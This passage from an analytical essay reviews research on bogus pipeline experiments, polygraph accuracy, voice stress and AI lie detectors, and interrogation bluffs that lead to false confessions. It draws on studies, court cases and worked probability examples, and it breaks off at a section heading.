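Smoking studies are better at distinguishing truthful answers from compliant ones, because smoke leaves traces in the body. In a typical study, a researcher collects saliva or breath samples from schoolchildren, tells them that a laboratory can detect smoking from the samples, and then hands out a questionnaire. The claim is often partly true. Smokers have more thiocyanate in their saliva and more carbon monoxide in their breath, although neither test is infallible. Some researchers analyse the samples, while others only pretend they will.

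Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley (1993), in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity...*, pooled 30 comparisons from 15 documents. The average effect, weighted by sample size, was barely above zero (d = 0.05). In 12 of the comparisons, the children or adults who expected a test reported less smoking than the control group.

The effect was much larger when researchers used the chemical test to exclude nonsmokers from the analysis. It was 0.31 in the six comparisons that did this and 0.02 in the other 24. Aguinis and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of smokers in most samples. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 pupils smoke, and that the threat of a test raises the number of smokers who admit it from 60 to 75. The effect among smokers is about 0.3. Across the whole school, however, reported smoking rises only from 6% to 7.5%, an effect of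 about 0.06, which most studies would be too small to detect.

The same arithmetic helps show whether people say what they think the machine expects. If the threat of a test also led one nonsmoker in twenty to claim to smoke, reported smoking would reach 12% and the effect would be about 0.2. The average effect across the 24 comparisons was nowhere near that. So the smoking studies suggest that the pipeline mostly gets more smokers to admit smoking and produces few false admissions. This evidence is indirect, since the six comparisons differed a good deal from one another, and excluding the nonsmokers also removes the people who might have made false admissions.

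The greater honesty of smokers is also poor evidence that the machine revealed anyone's true racial attitudes. Pupils know whether they have smoked, so they know what an accurate test would find. But a man who wonders whether he is secretly prejudiced may take his answer from what he thinks the machine will show. Compliance is therefore a bigger danger in the stereotype study than in the smoking studies.

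The way researchers presented the test mattered too. The average effect was 0.01 across nineteen comparisons that used a spoken explanation and 0.22 across five that used a video. Two live demonstrations, one of which also included a video, produced effects of 1.16 and 0.92. Both came from a single study, and the groups that saw them had only 15 and 21 people, too few to trust the exact size of the effects. Still, the pattern fits the care that Sigall and Page took with their accomplice, and it suggests that merely announcing a detector may have very little effect.

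### Drugs, drink and sensitive surveys

According to *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, the bogus pipeline has generally failed to raise reported substance use, at least among adolescents, and a meta-analysis on alcohol and marijuana also found no benefit. But Tourangeau and colleagues later used it to obtain more reports of sensitive behaviour, including drinking and illicit drug use. Lowe and colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women to a bogus pipeline or an ordinary questionnaire, and those given the bogus pipeline were nearly twice as likely to report drinking alcohol. Pregnant women have an unusually strong reason to hide their drinking, which leaves more for the procedure to uncover, whereas teenagers may have little to hide from the researcher.

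These studies usually assume that a higher figure is more accurate. Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling honest responding*, warn about this "more-is-better" fallacy in another survey technique, and their warning applies here too. Without a physical test to check the answers, a rise in admissions might include false ones. Arrestees questioned about drugs in jail using voice stress software are a harder case than students or pupils, partly because they have more to lose by answering honestly.

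Researchers have also used the procedure to study other subjects, including sexual behaviour, attraction and the beliefs of sex offenders. But *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* calls it ethically questionable, and survey researchers can encourage honesty without lying. Zaal and colleagues reviewed 121 experiments from 2017 to 2021 and found 13 kinds of method for reducing people's bias towards answers that make them look good. In a list experiment, for example, people say how many statements on a list they agree with, without saying which. Half of them see one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives an estimate of the share of people who agree with it. Most of the 20 papers that used this method reported that it reduced the bias.

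Only one smoking comparison has tested the bogus pipeline, which threatens to expose people who lie, against a method that protects people who tell the truth. That method was randomised response, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one, so nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. Reported smoking was slightly lower with the pipeline (d = −0.10), but the difference could have been due to chance.

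### People who believe the machine and lie anyway

Someone who believes a lie detector works can also try to beat it. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, Sip, Carmel and colleagues (2013) had 19 people "steal" a memory stick or a pair of earphones from an office and then questioned them in a brain scanner. The interrogator posed as an expert in criminal investigation. He showed them graphs that supposedly distinguished lies from truth, and said that a lie detector would be on for half of each session and off for the other half. The detector was two mock electrodes and a finger grip. Participants could keep the item if the interrogator couldn't tell that they had taken anything.

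One person confessed within the first few questions and another fell asleep. The other 17 lied whether they were told the detector was on or off. Eight of them said they tried to avoid detection with tactics such as controlling their breathing, thinking about something else, or delaying their truthful answers to cause confusion. In the brain scans, some areas linked to memory were more active when people lied with the detector "on", so the claim affected them even though it didn't make them confess.

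Incentives probably explain the difference from the charity experiment. Sip and colleagues told people they could keep a stolen memory stick if they lied successfully about the theft, which made lying part of the task. Elliott and colleagues asked students about someone else's cheating, with only a charity donation at stake. In the formula's terms, p may have been high in both cases, but the penalty for a detected lie in the scanner was only the loss of a memory stick that the participant had owned for about an hour.

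### Few tests with a supposed AI

Bogus pipeline experiments in which the claimed device is an AI seem to be very rare, and there may be none from 2023 to 2026. Recent work on AI lie detection has studied the people who receive the AI's verdict. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants read twelve short statements about past experiences and guessed which were lies with the help of an algorithm's predictions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) used clips from a game show to study how people use an AI lie detector when they learn how accurate it is. In both, the speakers had finished before any AI judged them, so it could not have changed what they said. Studies of job applicants who think an AI is assessing them are closer to bogus pipeline experiments, but they mainly measure how people present themselves.

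The older results hint at how people might respond to a claimed AI lie detector. The charity experiment suggests a fairly modest claim could be enough, and the smoking studies suggest people would need to see the system work. Many people have now seen AI do impressive things, but nobody seems to have tested whether that makes them believe in an AI lie detector without a demonstration. A good experiment would compare the AI claim with the same claim about a polygraph and include people with nothing to confess.

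## Lie detectors and the effect of believing in them

Unlike the machine in a bogus pipeline experiment, which detects nothing, a polygraph records real changes in the body, and people who take a real test may lose a career or go back to prison. Examiners often exaggerate what the polygraph can do, so it is partly a bluff, and it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the measurements and how much from people's belief in them.

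### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while an examiner asks questions. If some questions set off stronger reactions than others, the examiner treats those reactions as signs of lying. The theory is that lying takes more mental effort and causes more stress than telling the truth, and that this effort and stress cause physical reactions.

But the body shows stress whatever the cause. A truthful employee who is terrified of failing may react most strongly to the question that could end her career. A critique in Defense One (2025) notes that people also sweat and tremble from anger or frustration, and that no physiological reaction is specific to lying. The best-known scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), reached the same conclusion. It cited evidence that truthful people may react the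 way examiners expect liars to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others think they are guilty. According to MIT Technology Review, liars can also distort the readings by biting their tongue, stepping on a tack or thinking about their worst fear.

The Concealed Information Test, which the psychologist David Lykken developed in the 1950s, avoids part of this problem by testing for recognition instead of lying. The examiner might ask where a murder victim was found and read out six places. Only someone who knows the answer has a reason to react most strongly to the right one. An innocent person would do so by luck about one time in six, and on all of five such questions less than once in 7,000 times. A contributor to CREST's *The Polygraph*, a debate from a British centre for security research, calls this the best polygraph test available. But the examiner needs details that only a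 guilty person would know, so the test is no use for screening a whole workforce for past spying.

### Accuracy, and the trouble with screening

The National Research Council's committee estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies of tests about specific incidents, most of them mock crimes. It concluded that such tests distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" among people who haven't been trained to beat them.

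Even that assessment probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy in everyday use. Volunteers in a laboratory risk little by lying. In studies of real cases, the examiner often knew the evidence beforehand, and researchers often had no independent way to establish who had lied.

Screening employees is harder than investigating an incident, because the questions have to be general. An employee asked whether she has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may not know whether a careless remark at dinner counts. Spies are also very rare. The committee considered a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a test more accurate than it thought a real polygraph could be.

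| How the agency sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the suspicious setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. With the lenient setting, the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but clears eight of the ten spies. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who test positive, and polygraph examiners don't. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening their staff.

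### Usefulness that comes from belief

The same committee thought that polygraph screening might still be useful for deterring security violations, drawing out admissions, discouraging risky applicants and reassuring the public. These benefits depend on people believing that the machine will probably catch a liar and that failing would have serious consequences. In the compliance formula, the machine has to raise p, and the agency has to supply the penalty. The National Research Council wrote that any technique that people believe this about is likely to be useful "whether or not it is valid".

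The committee also knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. This does not prove that the two work equally well, because the committee found no direct scientific evidence on the usefulness of polygraphs and relied on field reports and indirect evidence.

Belief in the polygraph is dangerous when security officials hold it too, because they may relax other precautions once an employee has passed. Ideally, the staff would believe in the test and the people running security would not, but this is difficult to arrange because security officials may have to take the same test.

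The committee expected evidence against the polygraph to make it less useful in the long run, but more than twenty years later, US agencies still use it. A speaker in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs* (2026) calls it the only tool the country really has for catching spies. Belief in the polygraph may last because people take the test only every few years and rarely hear about others who lied and got away with it. Television also helps sustain that belief, and Issues in Science and Technology's *The Limits of the Polygraph* criticizes dramas in which the test accurately reveals hidden truths.

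### Sex offenders who expect a test

British evidence on admissions comes largely from people convicted of sexual offences. *An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) compared 332 offenders released into areas of England with compulsory tests and 303 released into areas without them. Offenders could be sent back to prison for an admission, but not for a failed test alone. Supervising officers reported that 76.5% of the tested offenders disclosed something relevant to their risk or supervision, compared with 51.2% of the untested offenders. The tested offenders made an average of 2.60 disclosures each, compared with 1.25 for the untested offenders.

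Where an offender lived determined his group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The tested group had also spent longer in the community, an average of 343 days compared with 272, which gave them more time to break rules and to admit it. They made about twice as many disclosures, but about 65% more per day in the community. Officers did not rate the extra disclosures as more serious than the usual ones.

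A later evaluation addressed the problem of unlike groups by assigning people at random. In *An Evaluation of Polygraph Testing by Police*, Wood, Alleyne and colleagues followed 557 convicted offenders between 2017 and 2019, some given polygraph tests and the others ordinary police supervision. Those in the polygraph group were nearly six times as likely to disclose something that changed how the police managed them. Like the students in the charity experiment, they made more disclosures before the test than after it. Those who failed the test tended to disclose more afterwards.

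The same report covers 104 offenders who applied to end their duty to keep the police informed of their whereabouts and circumstances. They had strong reason to keep quiet, yet nearly half of those who took a polygraph test disclosed something relevant to their risk. None of the untested applicants did, and their applications were nearly five times as likely to succeed as those of tested applicants.

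Supporters reasonably argue that these admissions help the police protect the public, for example by showing which offenders need more home visits. But a polygraph session includes an interview beforehand and a discussion afterwards, while the comparison groups had only ordinary supervision. Some of the disclosures may therefore have come from the extra hour of pointed questions rather than from the machine. A fair test would give the comparison group the same interview with no machine, and a third group the same interview with an inert one. Some of the admissions may also have been false, since researchers had no way to check them comparable to the chemical tests used in smoking studies.

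More admissions do not necessarily mean fewer crimes. Gannon and colleagues describe an American study by McGrath and others that matched offenders who took polygraph tests with similar offenders who did not. It found no meaningful difference in sexual reoffending over five years, although 2.9% of the polygraph group committed a violent offence, compared with 11.5% of the others. The average offender took a test only about once every 22 months, which may have been too seldom to deter much. *Why polygraph testing does not consistently lead to reduced recidivism* (Alleyne, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature and found no consistent reduction in reoffending.

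A small British study from 2004 suggests that announcing a test may not be enough to change behaviour. Grubin and colleagues told some offenders that they would face a polygraph in three months, and others only that they would have a "behaviour review". At the test, 78% of the 50 offenders failed, and they disclosed an average of 2.45 risky behaviours each. Six months later, when everyone knew what to expect, only 21 of the 50 returned, and 71% of them passed. Experiencing the first test seems to have deterred them, but the offenders who had been behaving worst may have stayed away.

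### Voice stress software in a county jail

Police can also buy software that supposedly detects lies from stress in the voice. It costs less than a polygraph examination and doesn't require attaching anything to the suspect. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) tested two of the most popular programs, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA). The maker of CVSA claimed more than 1,400 US police departments as users. At the average price of $11,500 for equipment and training, those departments would have spent more than $16 million.

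The researchers interviewed a random sample of 319 men who had arrived at the Oklahoma County jail within the past 24 hours. They told the men that a computer program would detect deceptive answers and that they would have to give a urine sample afterwards. They used one program for part of the study and the other for the rest. They asked about marijuana use in the past 30 days and about cocaine, heroin, methamphetamine and PCP use in the past 72 hours, then used the urine tests to identify who had lied.

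On average across the five drugs, the programs flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. For marijuana and methamphetamine, they flagged truthful answers more often than lies. LVA did slightly better than CVSA, catching 21% of lies on average against 8%, but its best results were for PCP and opiates, which very few men had lied about.

Training didn't help. Examiners from the companies caught 4.4% of the lies when they read the same LVA output, while the researchers, with a week's training, had caught 14.9%. The CVSA expert could not reach a verdict on about half of the recordings. The programs still classified about 85% of answers correctly, because most answers were true and the software flagged only a minority of answers as lies.

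The men lied less than arrestees in an earlier survey at the same jail, in which interviewers recorded answers with pen and paper. The table shows what share of men whose urine tested positive for a drug denied using it.

| Drug | Earlier survey, no software (2003) | With voice software (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five | 40% | 14% |
| Marijuana | 33% | 11% |
| Cocaine | 52% | 46% |
| Methamphetamine | 62% | 40% |
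| PCP | 100% | 56% |

Suppose that 1,000 men who have recently used drugs are questioned with the software and, as in the jail, 140 of them lie. At the average rates, the software flags 21 of the liars and 73 of the 860 who told the truth, so nearly four-fifths of the 94 flags are wrong. At the rate in the earlier survey, about 400 of the men would have lied. If the claim about the software accounts for the whole difference, the claim prevented about 260 lies, while the software caught 21.

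It is far from certain that the device on the interviewer's desk caused the gap between the two surveys. The same research team ran both in the same jail with mostly the same procedure, and a gap of this size would almost never arise by chance. But the team did not randomly assign men to the surveys, which took place about three years apart. Men arrested in 2006 may have been more willing to admit to marijuana use regardless of the device. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), the earlier survey also took 20 minutes and the later one only five. Men facing a long survey may deny everything in the hope of finishing sooner.

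The result is more puzzling because men in both surveys knew they would have to give a urine sample, and a urine test detects drug use far better than voice software does. By the compliance formula, the software should have added very little to p for anyone who believed in the urine test. Perhaps the men worried more about a machine that could contradict them on the spot than about a laboratory result that came after the conversation. Or perhaps the software made less difference than the table suggests. The small change for cocaine fits the second explanation, although men with more to lose by admitting cocaine use may have been harder to persuade.

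The claim most likely reduced lying, but the study cannot measure by how much. Interviewers could find out by tossing a coin before each interview to decide whether to mention the software.

### A cardboard box covered in foil

JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Defense Department, reviewed lie detection in 2008. *Quest for Truth* (Aftergood, 2021) reports that the panel called voice stress analysis "useless". The panel added that "a cardboard box covered in aluminum foil would be far cheaper" and could still make people more honest by leading them to believe that a lie detector was present.

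The joke fits the jail results, and unlike the software, a box would not flag 73 truthful men in every 860. But people might see through a box more easily than through a program that draws graphs and comes with a training course. Any deterrent effect could also wear off. The National Institute of Justice warned that the software might stop deterring lies as word spread about its poor results.

From 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions and local councils tested voice analysis software on telephone calls from people claiming welfare benefits, to pick out claims that deserved a closer look. Results varied between trials, and the government dropped the idea in 2010. Even a fall in claims would not have shown that the software could recognise a lie. Callers who knew about it and gave up might have been cheats deterred by its supposed ability to detect lies, or honest people afraid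 that sounding nervous would get them into trouble.

### From sensors to AI

Several companies and research groups have tried to replace the polygraph examiner with an algorithm. EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, uses infrared cameras to measure people's pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen, then gives them a credibility score. The Intercept (2023) found that a member of the company's advisory board had said in 2020 that he did not use EyeDetect. He thought the database behind it was still small and came mostly from one laboratory.

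The Pentagon tried EyeDetect on staff at the Defense Intelligence Agency, with mixed results. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that officials then paid a national laboratory to build the government its own scoring algorithm. Congress added $3 million in the 2023 budget, and field trials followed. As of 2025, no directive authorised agencies to use such scores to decide who gets a security clearance.

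The EU funded the iBorderCtrl project, which ran from 2016 to 2019. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software analysed their faces for signs of lying. A published test of the method involved only about 30 people, who lied or told the truth on instruction.

All these systems need examples of known lies and known truths to learn from. Laboratories can produce them, but from people with little to lose, and records of real interviews seldom establish who was lying. In 2003, the National Research Council thought that computers might in theory score polygraph charts better than people do by using more of the information in them, but it expected only a modest improvement. AI has advanced enormously since then, but a system that interprets pulse and sweat better still has to infer lying from signs that fear also produces. An AI that compared a person's story with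 documents would not have that problem, though it would be checking facts instead of interpreting physical signs.

Some newer detectors analyze only a person's words. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained one on short written statements, some true and some false. It classified 66.9% of them correctly, more than people did. The researchers then asked 2,040 participants to judge statements. Without the tool, people were reluctant to accuse anyone. Given the choice, only a minority asked for its prediction, but those who did mostly followed it and made more accusations.

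If one statement in ten is a lie, and a tool correctly classifies about two-thirds of lies and two-thirds of truths, then about 82% of the statements it flags as lies are true. A claimed lie detector can frighten the people it judges, and it can also embolden the people who receive its verdicts.

In 2025, researchers at Michigan State University and the University of Oklahoma published experiments in which AI models judged whether people on recordings were lying. In clips from interrogations, the AI recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, so it judged about four in five truthful people to be liars. The jail software made the opposite mistake and believed nearly everyone. Both were about equally bad at telling lies from truths, since each flagged lies only five or six percentage points more often than truths. Newer models may do better.

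### The Pentagon's search for leakers and a better machine

In September 2026, news outlets reported that Pentagon investigators had given polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reported that the investigators were looking for whoever had been leaking to journalists. The leaks concerned weapons stockpiles, and *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (CBS News) cited sources who said that some of the highest-ranking officials in the military had taken the test. *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (The New Indian Express, 2026) noted that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had not.

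A leak inquiry suits the polygraph better than routine screening, because the examiner can ask about a specific event. But suppose that one of the 50 was the leaker and that the test was as good as the committee's hypothetical test at its suspicious setting. It would have an 80% chance of failing the leaker, and it would also fail about eight of the 49 innocent officers. Anyone who failed would have less than a one in ten chance of being the leaker.

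The tests may have worked better as a deterrent. Deccan Chronicle's *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (2026) puts the Joint Staff at roughly 1,500 to 2,000 people, so about 97% had not taken a test but could read that they might be next. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026), Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, doubts that the results deserve much confidence and is wary of how certain they can seem. An investigator who is certain of them could ruin an innocent officer's career and stop looking for the leaker.

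Later that month, reporters described a plan by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, to develop a new machine called "Polygraph Next". According to *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026), the agency had requested $30.3 million over five years, which Congress had not yet approved. The agency wanted AI and machine learning to score tests, and "standoff sensing" to take readings from a person's body without attaching anything to it. The uses would include vetting staff and detecting insider threats.

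The Pentagon had already paid for prototypes in 2023. One of the companies it chose, Presage Technologies, says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras. Another, Altec Research, tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity.

The new programme's stated aim is to make polygraph assessments more accurate and reliable. Some critics of the current test also hope that AI will help. The speaker on Federal News Network who called the polygraph the country's only real tool also said that it measures physiology, not truth, and predicted that AI would eventually produce something better.

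Other experts expect AI to make matters worse. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that they told MIT Technology Review AI lie detection is "the worst of both worlds". According to Stanciuc, they object that AI adds its own uncertainty to an already weak test. In 2008, JASON was sceptical of remote sensing and found none of the technologies mature. Cameras have improved since then, and Presage's claim about heart rates may well be true, but an accurate pulse reading from across a room is no more specific to lying than one from an arm cuff.

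The agency has since said more about what the project leaves out. Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, had found slides showing that, as of July, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors told her that such tools lacked scientific support, would compound errors and might violate civil liberties. In a reply dated 30 September, which she published on 5 October, the agency said that its current research did not use generative AI, large language models, facial movement coding, analysis of fleeting expressions or any voice analysis, but that it would "continue to monitor" those technologies.

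The statement excludes some of the methods with the weakest record, including voice analysis. But the agency did not address the models in the slides that search speech and writing for deceptive patterns, and its list of exclusions does not mention machine-learning scores or standoff sensing. Standoff sensing would also make it harder for staff to know whether they are being tested. An officer taking a polygraph can feel the sensors and knows when the test is over, but she could not tell whether a camera in a meeting room was measuring her pulse, even if a notice said it was.

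## Interrogation with invented machine evidence

A polygraph examiner who exaggerates usually has a real chart, but interrogators can also invent a machine's findings. In a false-evidence ploy, the interrogator falsely states that evidence against the suspect already exists, for example by saying "face recognition software picked you out of the shop's video" when there was no match. In the bluff technique, the interrogator pretends to have evidence that someone will check, without claiming that it incriminates the suspect. An example is saying "we've sent the shop's video off for face recognition" when no video exists.

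American police are usually allowed to lie to suspects about evidence. The Jury Expert, a trial consultants' journal, cites a survey in which 92% of more than 630 detectives in the United States and Canada reported using false-evidence ploys. Richard Leo, who observed real interrogations for a study published in 1996, found that police confronted suspects with false evidence in 30% of cases. Logan notes in *Deepfakes in Interrogations* (2025) that suspects confessed in 83% of the cases where police lied about evidence and in 78% of the cases where they described real evidence. The gap is small, and the cases where police lied may have been different in kind from those where they described real evidence.

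### Why a bluff ought to spare the innocent

The argument for bluffing is that a guilty suspect expects the check to expose him, so he may as well confess and hope for leniency, while an innocent suspect expects it to clear him and has no reason to confess. In a false-evidence ploy, by contrast, the interrogator tells the suspect, guilty or innocent, that evidence already incriminates him.

This argument leaves out what it costs a suspect to go on being questioned. Suppose that he weighs up only his own interests. He confesses if

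chance of conviction after confessing × penalty after confessing < chance of conviction after denying × penalty after denying + cost of further questioning

In a hypothetical example, the penalty is 100 for a suspect who denies the crime and 60 for one who confesses, and further questioning is as bad for him as a penalty of 5. The chances in the table are the suspect's own estimates.

| Suspect and tactic | Chance of conviction if he denies | Chance of conviction if he confesses | Expected cost of denying | Expected cost of confessing |
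|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty, no tactic | 40% | 100% | 45 | 60 |
| Guilty, bluff | 90% | 100% | 95 | 60 |
| Innocent, no tactic | 10% | 100% | 15 | 60 |
| Innocent, false-evidence ploy | 80% | 100% | 85 | 60 |
| Innocent, bluff | 1% | 1% | 6 | 0.6 |

The bluff can make innocent suspects confess as well as the guilty ones it is meant for. An innocent suspect who trusts the laboratory thinks its result will soon overturn anything he signs, so he worries only about the questioning, and signing ends that. The more accurate he believes the test to be, the safer a confession looks. His belief in the test can therefore harm him, whereas a polite agent in the call centre has nothing to fear from believing that the AI is accurate.

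Innocent people are already inclined to take such risks. Kassin argued in *On the Psychology of Confessions* that they give up their rights because they naively expect others to see that they are innocent. In a simulated interrogation described in The Jury Expert, 81% of the "innocent" suspects waived their right to silence, compared with 36% of the "guilty" ones.

### The crashed computer

Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel published the first laboratory test of false confessions in 1996 as *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*. The experimenter warned each student not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The student then typed letters that another person read aloud, at either a fast or a slow pace. The computer crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. Every student was innocent and at first denied it.

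The person reading the letters was secretly working with the experimenter. She said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had seen nothing. Her false testimony raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48% to 94%, and the share who privately told someone else that they had done it from 12% to 55%. Some students also made up details of how it happened. The false evidence came from a person, though, and the supposed offense was an accidental keypress that a student might well have missed.

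Kassin and Jennifer Perillo later used the same set-up, at the slow pace, to test the effect of a claim about a machine. In the bluff condition, the experimenter said that a server in another room had recorded every keystroke, which would show whether the student had hit ALT. She said she couldn't check yet because only her professor had the password. Perillo and Kassin recruited 79 students and analysed the results for 71.

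| What the student heard after denying it | Number of students | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|
| The witness saw nothing | 15 | 27% |
| The witness saw the student's hands nowhere near the key | 14 | 36% |
| The witness saw the student hit the key | 14 | 79% |
| A server had recorded the keystrokes | 15 | 87% |
| A server had recorded them, and the witness saw the student hit the key | 13 | 77% |

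A keystroke log would have cleared all of these students, yet hearing about it tripled the rate of false confessions. This bluff was at least as effective as the false witness, though only seven of the 71 students came to believe that they had hit the key.

In the second experiment, 38 students faced either the bluff or no tactic and were then asked to explain their decisions. The reported confession rates were 74% with the bluff and 47% without it, although the reported total of 22 confessions implies that the second figure should be 42%. Most students were completely certain of their innocence. Three-quarters of those who confessed after the bluff gave it as a reason, typically saying that they expected the check to clear them. Three students who refused to sign also cited the bluff, saying that they were happy to wait for the result.

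### An accusation of cheating

Nobody is guilty in the crashed-computer experiment, so it cannot show whether a tactic also gets more confessions from guilty people. For their third experiment, Perillo and Kassin adapted a procedure from Russano, Meissner and colleagues' *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm* (2005). Students answered some questions with a partner and others alone. In half of the sessions, the partner, who was in on the experiment, asked the student for help on a question each was supposed to answer alone. Students who helped were guilty of cheating.

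An experimenter who did not know who had cheated then accused each student of cheating and mentioned the university's honour code. She told half of them that a hidden camera had filmed the session, but that a technician who could open the file would not arrive for several hours. The analysis covered 59 students.

| What the student heard | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed |
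|---|---|---|
| Accusation only | 87% | 0% |
| Accusation and claim about a camera | 93% | 50% |

Twenty-one students confessed after the bluff, eight of them innocent. The bluff had little room to increase confessions among the guilty, because nearly all of them confessed without it, several out of fear that their partner would give them away. The experiment therefore measured the bluff's harm to innocent people much better than its benefit against guilty people who resist confessing. The groups were also small. If the true rate of false confessions without the bluff were 10%, a group of 14 would still produce none about a quarter of the time.

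### The trainers' objection

John E. Reid and Associates, whose interrogation method is the most widely used in the United States, rejected the third experiment. In its *Research Review* (2011), the company argues that the experimenter in effect promised innocent students that signing would do them no harm if the camera cleared them, and that any court would throw out a confession police obtained that way. It also objects that the students only signed a prepared statement and gave no account of what they had done. The company says that real interrogators who lie about evidence claim it clearly implicates the suspect, and that an innocent person would hold out, knowing such evidence could not exist.

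The point about the promise has some merit, because students who hesitated were told that they obviously wouldn't get into trouble if the recording showed they hadn't cheated. But the first two experiments included no such assurance, and the bluff still increased false confessions, although less was at stake.

The claim that innocent people will see through false evidence is much weaker. Students in the 1996 experiment didn't, and Logan reports that police used false-evidence ploys in the vast majority of the false-confession cases that ended in exoneration. An innocent suspect may know the evidence is wrong and still expect a jury to believe it. Even according to Reid's manual, an innocent person might plausibly confess if police used false evidence to convince him both that a court would convict him whatever he said and that confessing would bring leniency.

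Perillo and Kassin answer the charge of artificiality by saying that their hypothesis came from real suspects. Jeffrey Deskovic confessed to a rape and murder during a six-hour interrogation after police told him they had collected DNA from the scene for testing. He later explained that he had been afraid and had expected the test to clear him. The test did exclude him, but a jury convicted him anyway, and he was freed only 16 years later, after the DNA matched the real killer. After 19 hours of interrogation, Todd Johnson confessed to killing his wife when police said they were sending blood from his car to a laboratory. He was exhausted and knew the blood could not be hers. A court eventually acquitted him.

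These cases show that innocent people reason this way when the stakes are highest, though not how often. Logan reports that 460 of 3,651 exonerations (13%) involved false confessions, but nobody counts the innocent suspects who hear a bluff and refuse to confess.

### How tactics change what a confession proves

A confession is useful as evidence to the extent that guilty people are more likely to confess than innocent people. The ratio of the guilty confession rate to the innocent one measures this. Russano and colleagues calculated it for 296 students in their cheating experiment. They tested two tactics, but not bluffs. One was minimisation, in which the interrogator offers sympathy and face-saving excuses. The other was a deal, in which signing would settle the matter quickly but require the student to return for another session.

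| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

By Bayes' rule, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by this ratio. If half of all suspects are guilty, a confession obtained without either tactic raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 88%, while one obtained with both raises it only to 67%. The ratio for the hidden-camera bluff was 1.86, so a confession obtained that way would raise the probability to 65%.

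The extra confessions are even weaker evidence of guilt than these averages suggest. If police question 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, using both tactics instead of neither produces 41 more true confessions and 37 more false ones. So the people who confess because of the tactics are almost as likely to be innocent as guilty. A detective who counts only confessions would see the total rise from 52 to 130 and think the tactics were working. The exact rates would surely differ in a police station, where confessing to a crime has far worse consequences than admitting to cheating in a psychology experiment.

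Later evidence may not correct the mistake. Logan describes how police often stop looking for other suspects once they have a confession. Forensic examiners may adjust their findings to match it, and witnesses may change their testimony. A jury can then see several pieces of evidence that appear to support one another but all depend on the same confession.

### Suspects told that they had failed a test

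In Hawaii, police gave a suspect named Matsumoto a polygraph test. The result was inconclusive, but they told him he had failed, and he confessed. The state's Supreme Court suppressed the confession in 2019. It reasoned that a person who has told the truth doesn't expect police to falsify a test result, and that a falsified result can pressure him to change his story or even convince him that he committed the crime.

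A dissent in the Kansas Supreme Court's *State of Kansas v. Phillip Jason Garrett* (2024) describes how police in Salina, Kansas, questioned a man who denied an accusation that he had sexually abused a child. They asked him to take a CVSA test, apparently with the same voice stress program that caught only 8% of lies at the Oklahoma jail. When he worried that his nerves would affect the result, a sergeant assured him that they wouldn't and that the test was "100% effective". A defence expert later testified that the test was no better than flipping a coin.

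The examiner really had concluded that the suspect's voice showed stress, so the officers did not invent the result. They told him about it, and by the dissenting judge's account he confessed less than ten minutes later. The trial judge allowed the confession, then excluded it 18 months later. The Supreme Court let the prosecution use the confession without deciding whether it was true. The majority thought the police had exaggerated but had not committed misconduct. The suspect was an adult of apparently average intelligence, the interview was not unusually long, and the officers had not relied heavily on the result.

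The majority also found no evidence that the officers knew the test was so poor. This reasoning protects police who believe a vendor's advertising, even though a sincere claim of perfect accuracy puts the same pressure on a suspect as a lie. Police lied about the result in Hawaii and overstated the machine's accuracy in Kansas, but both men had reason to think that scientific evidence had proved them guilty.

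### What American courts allow

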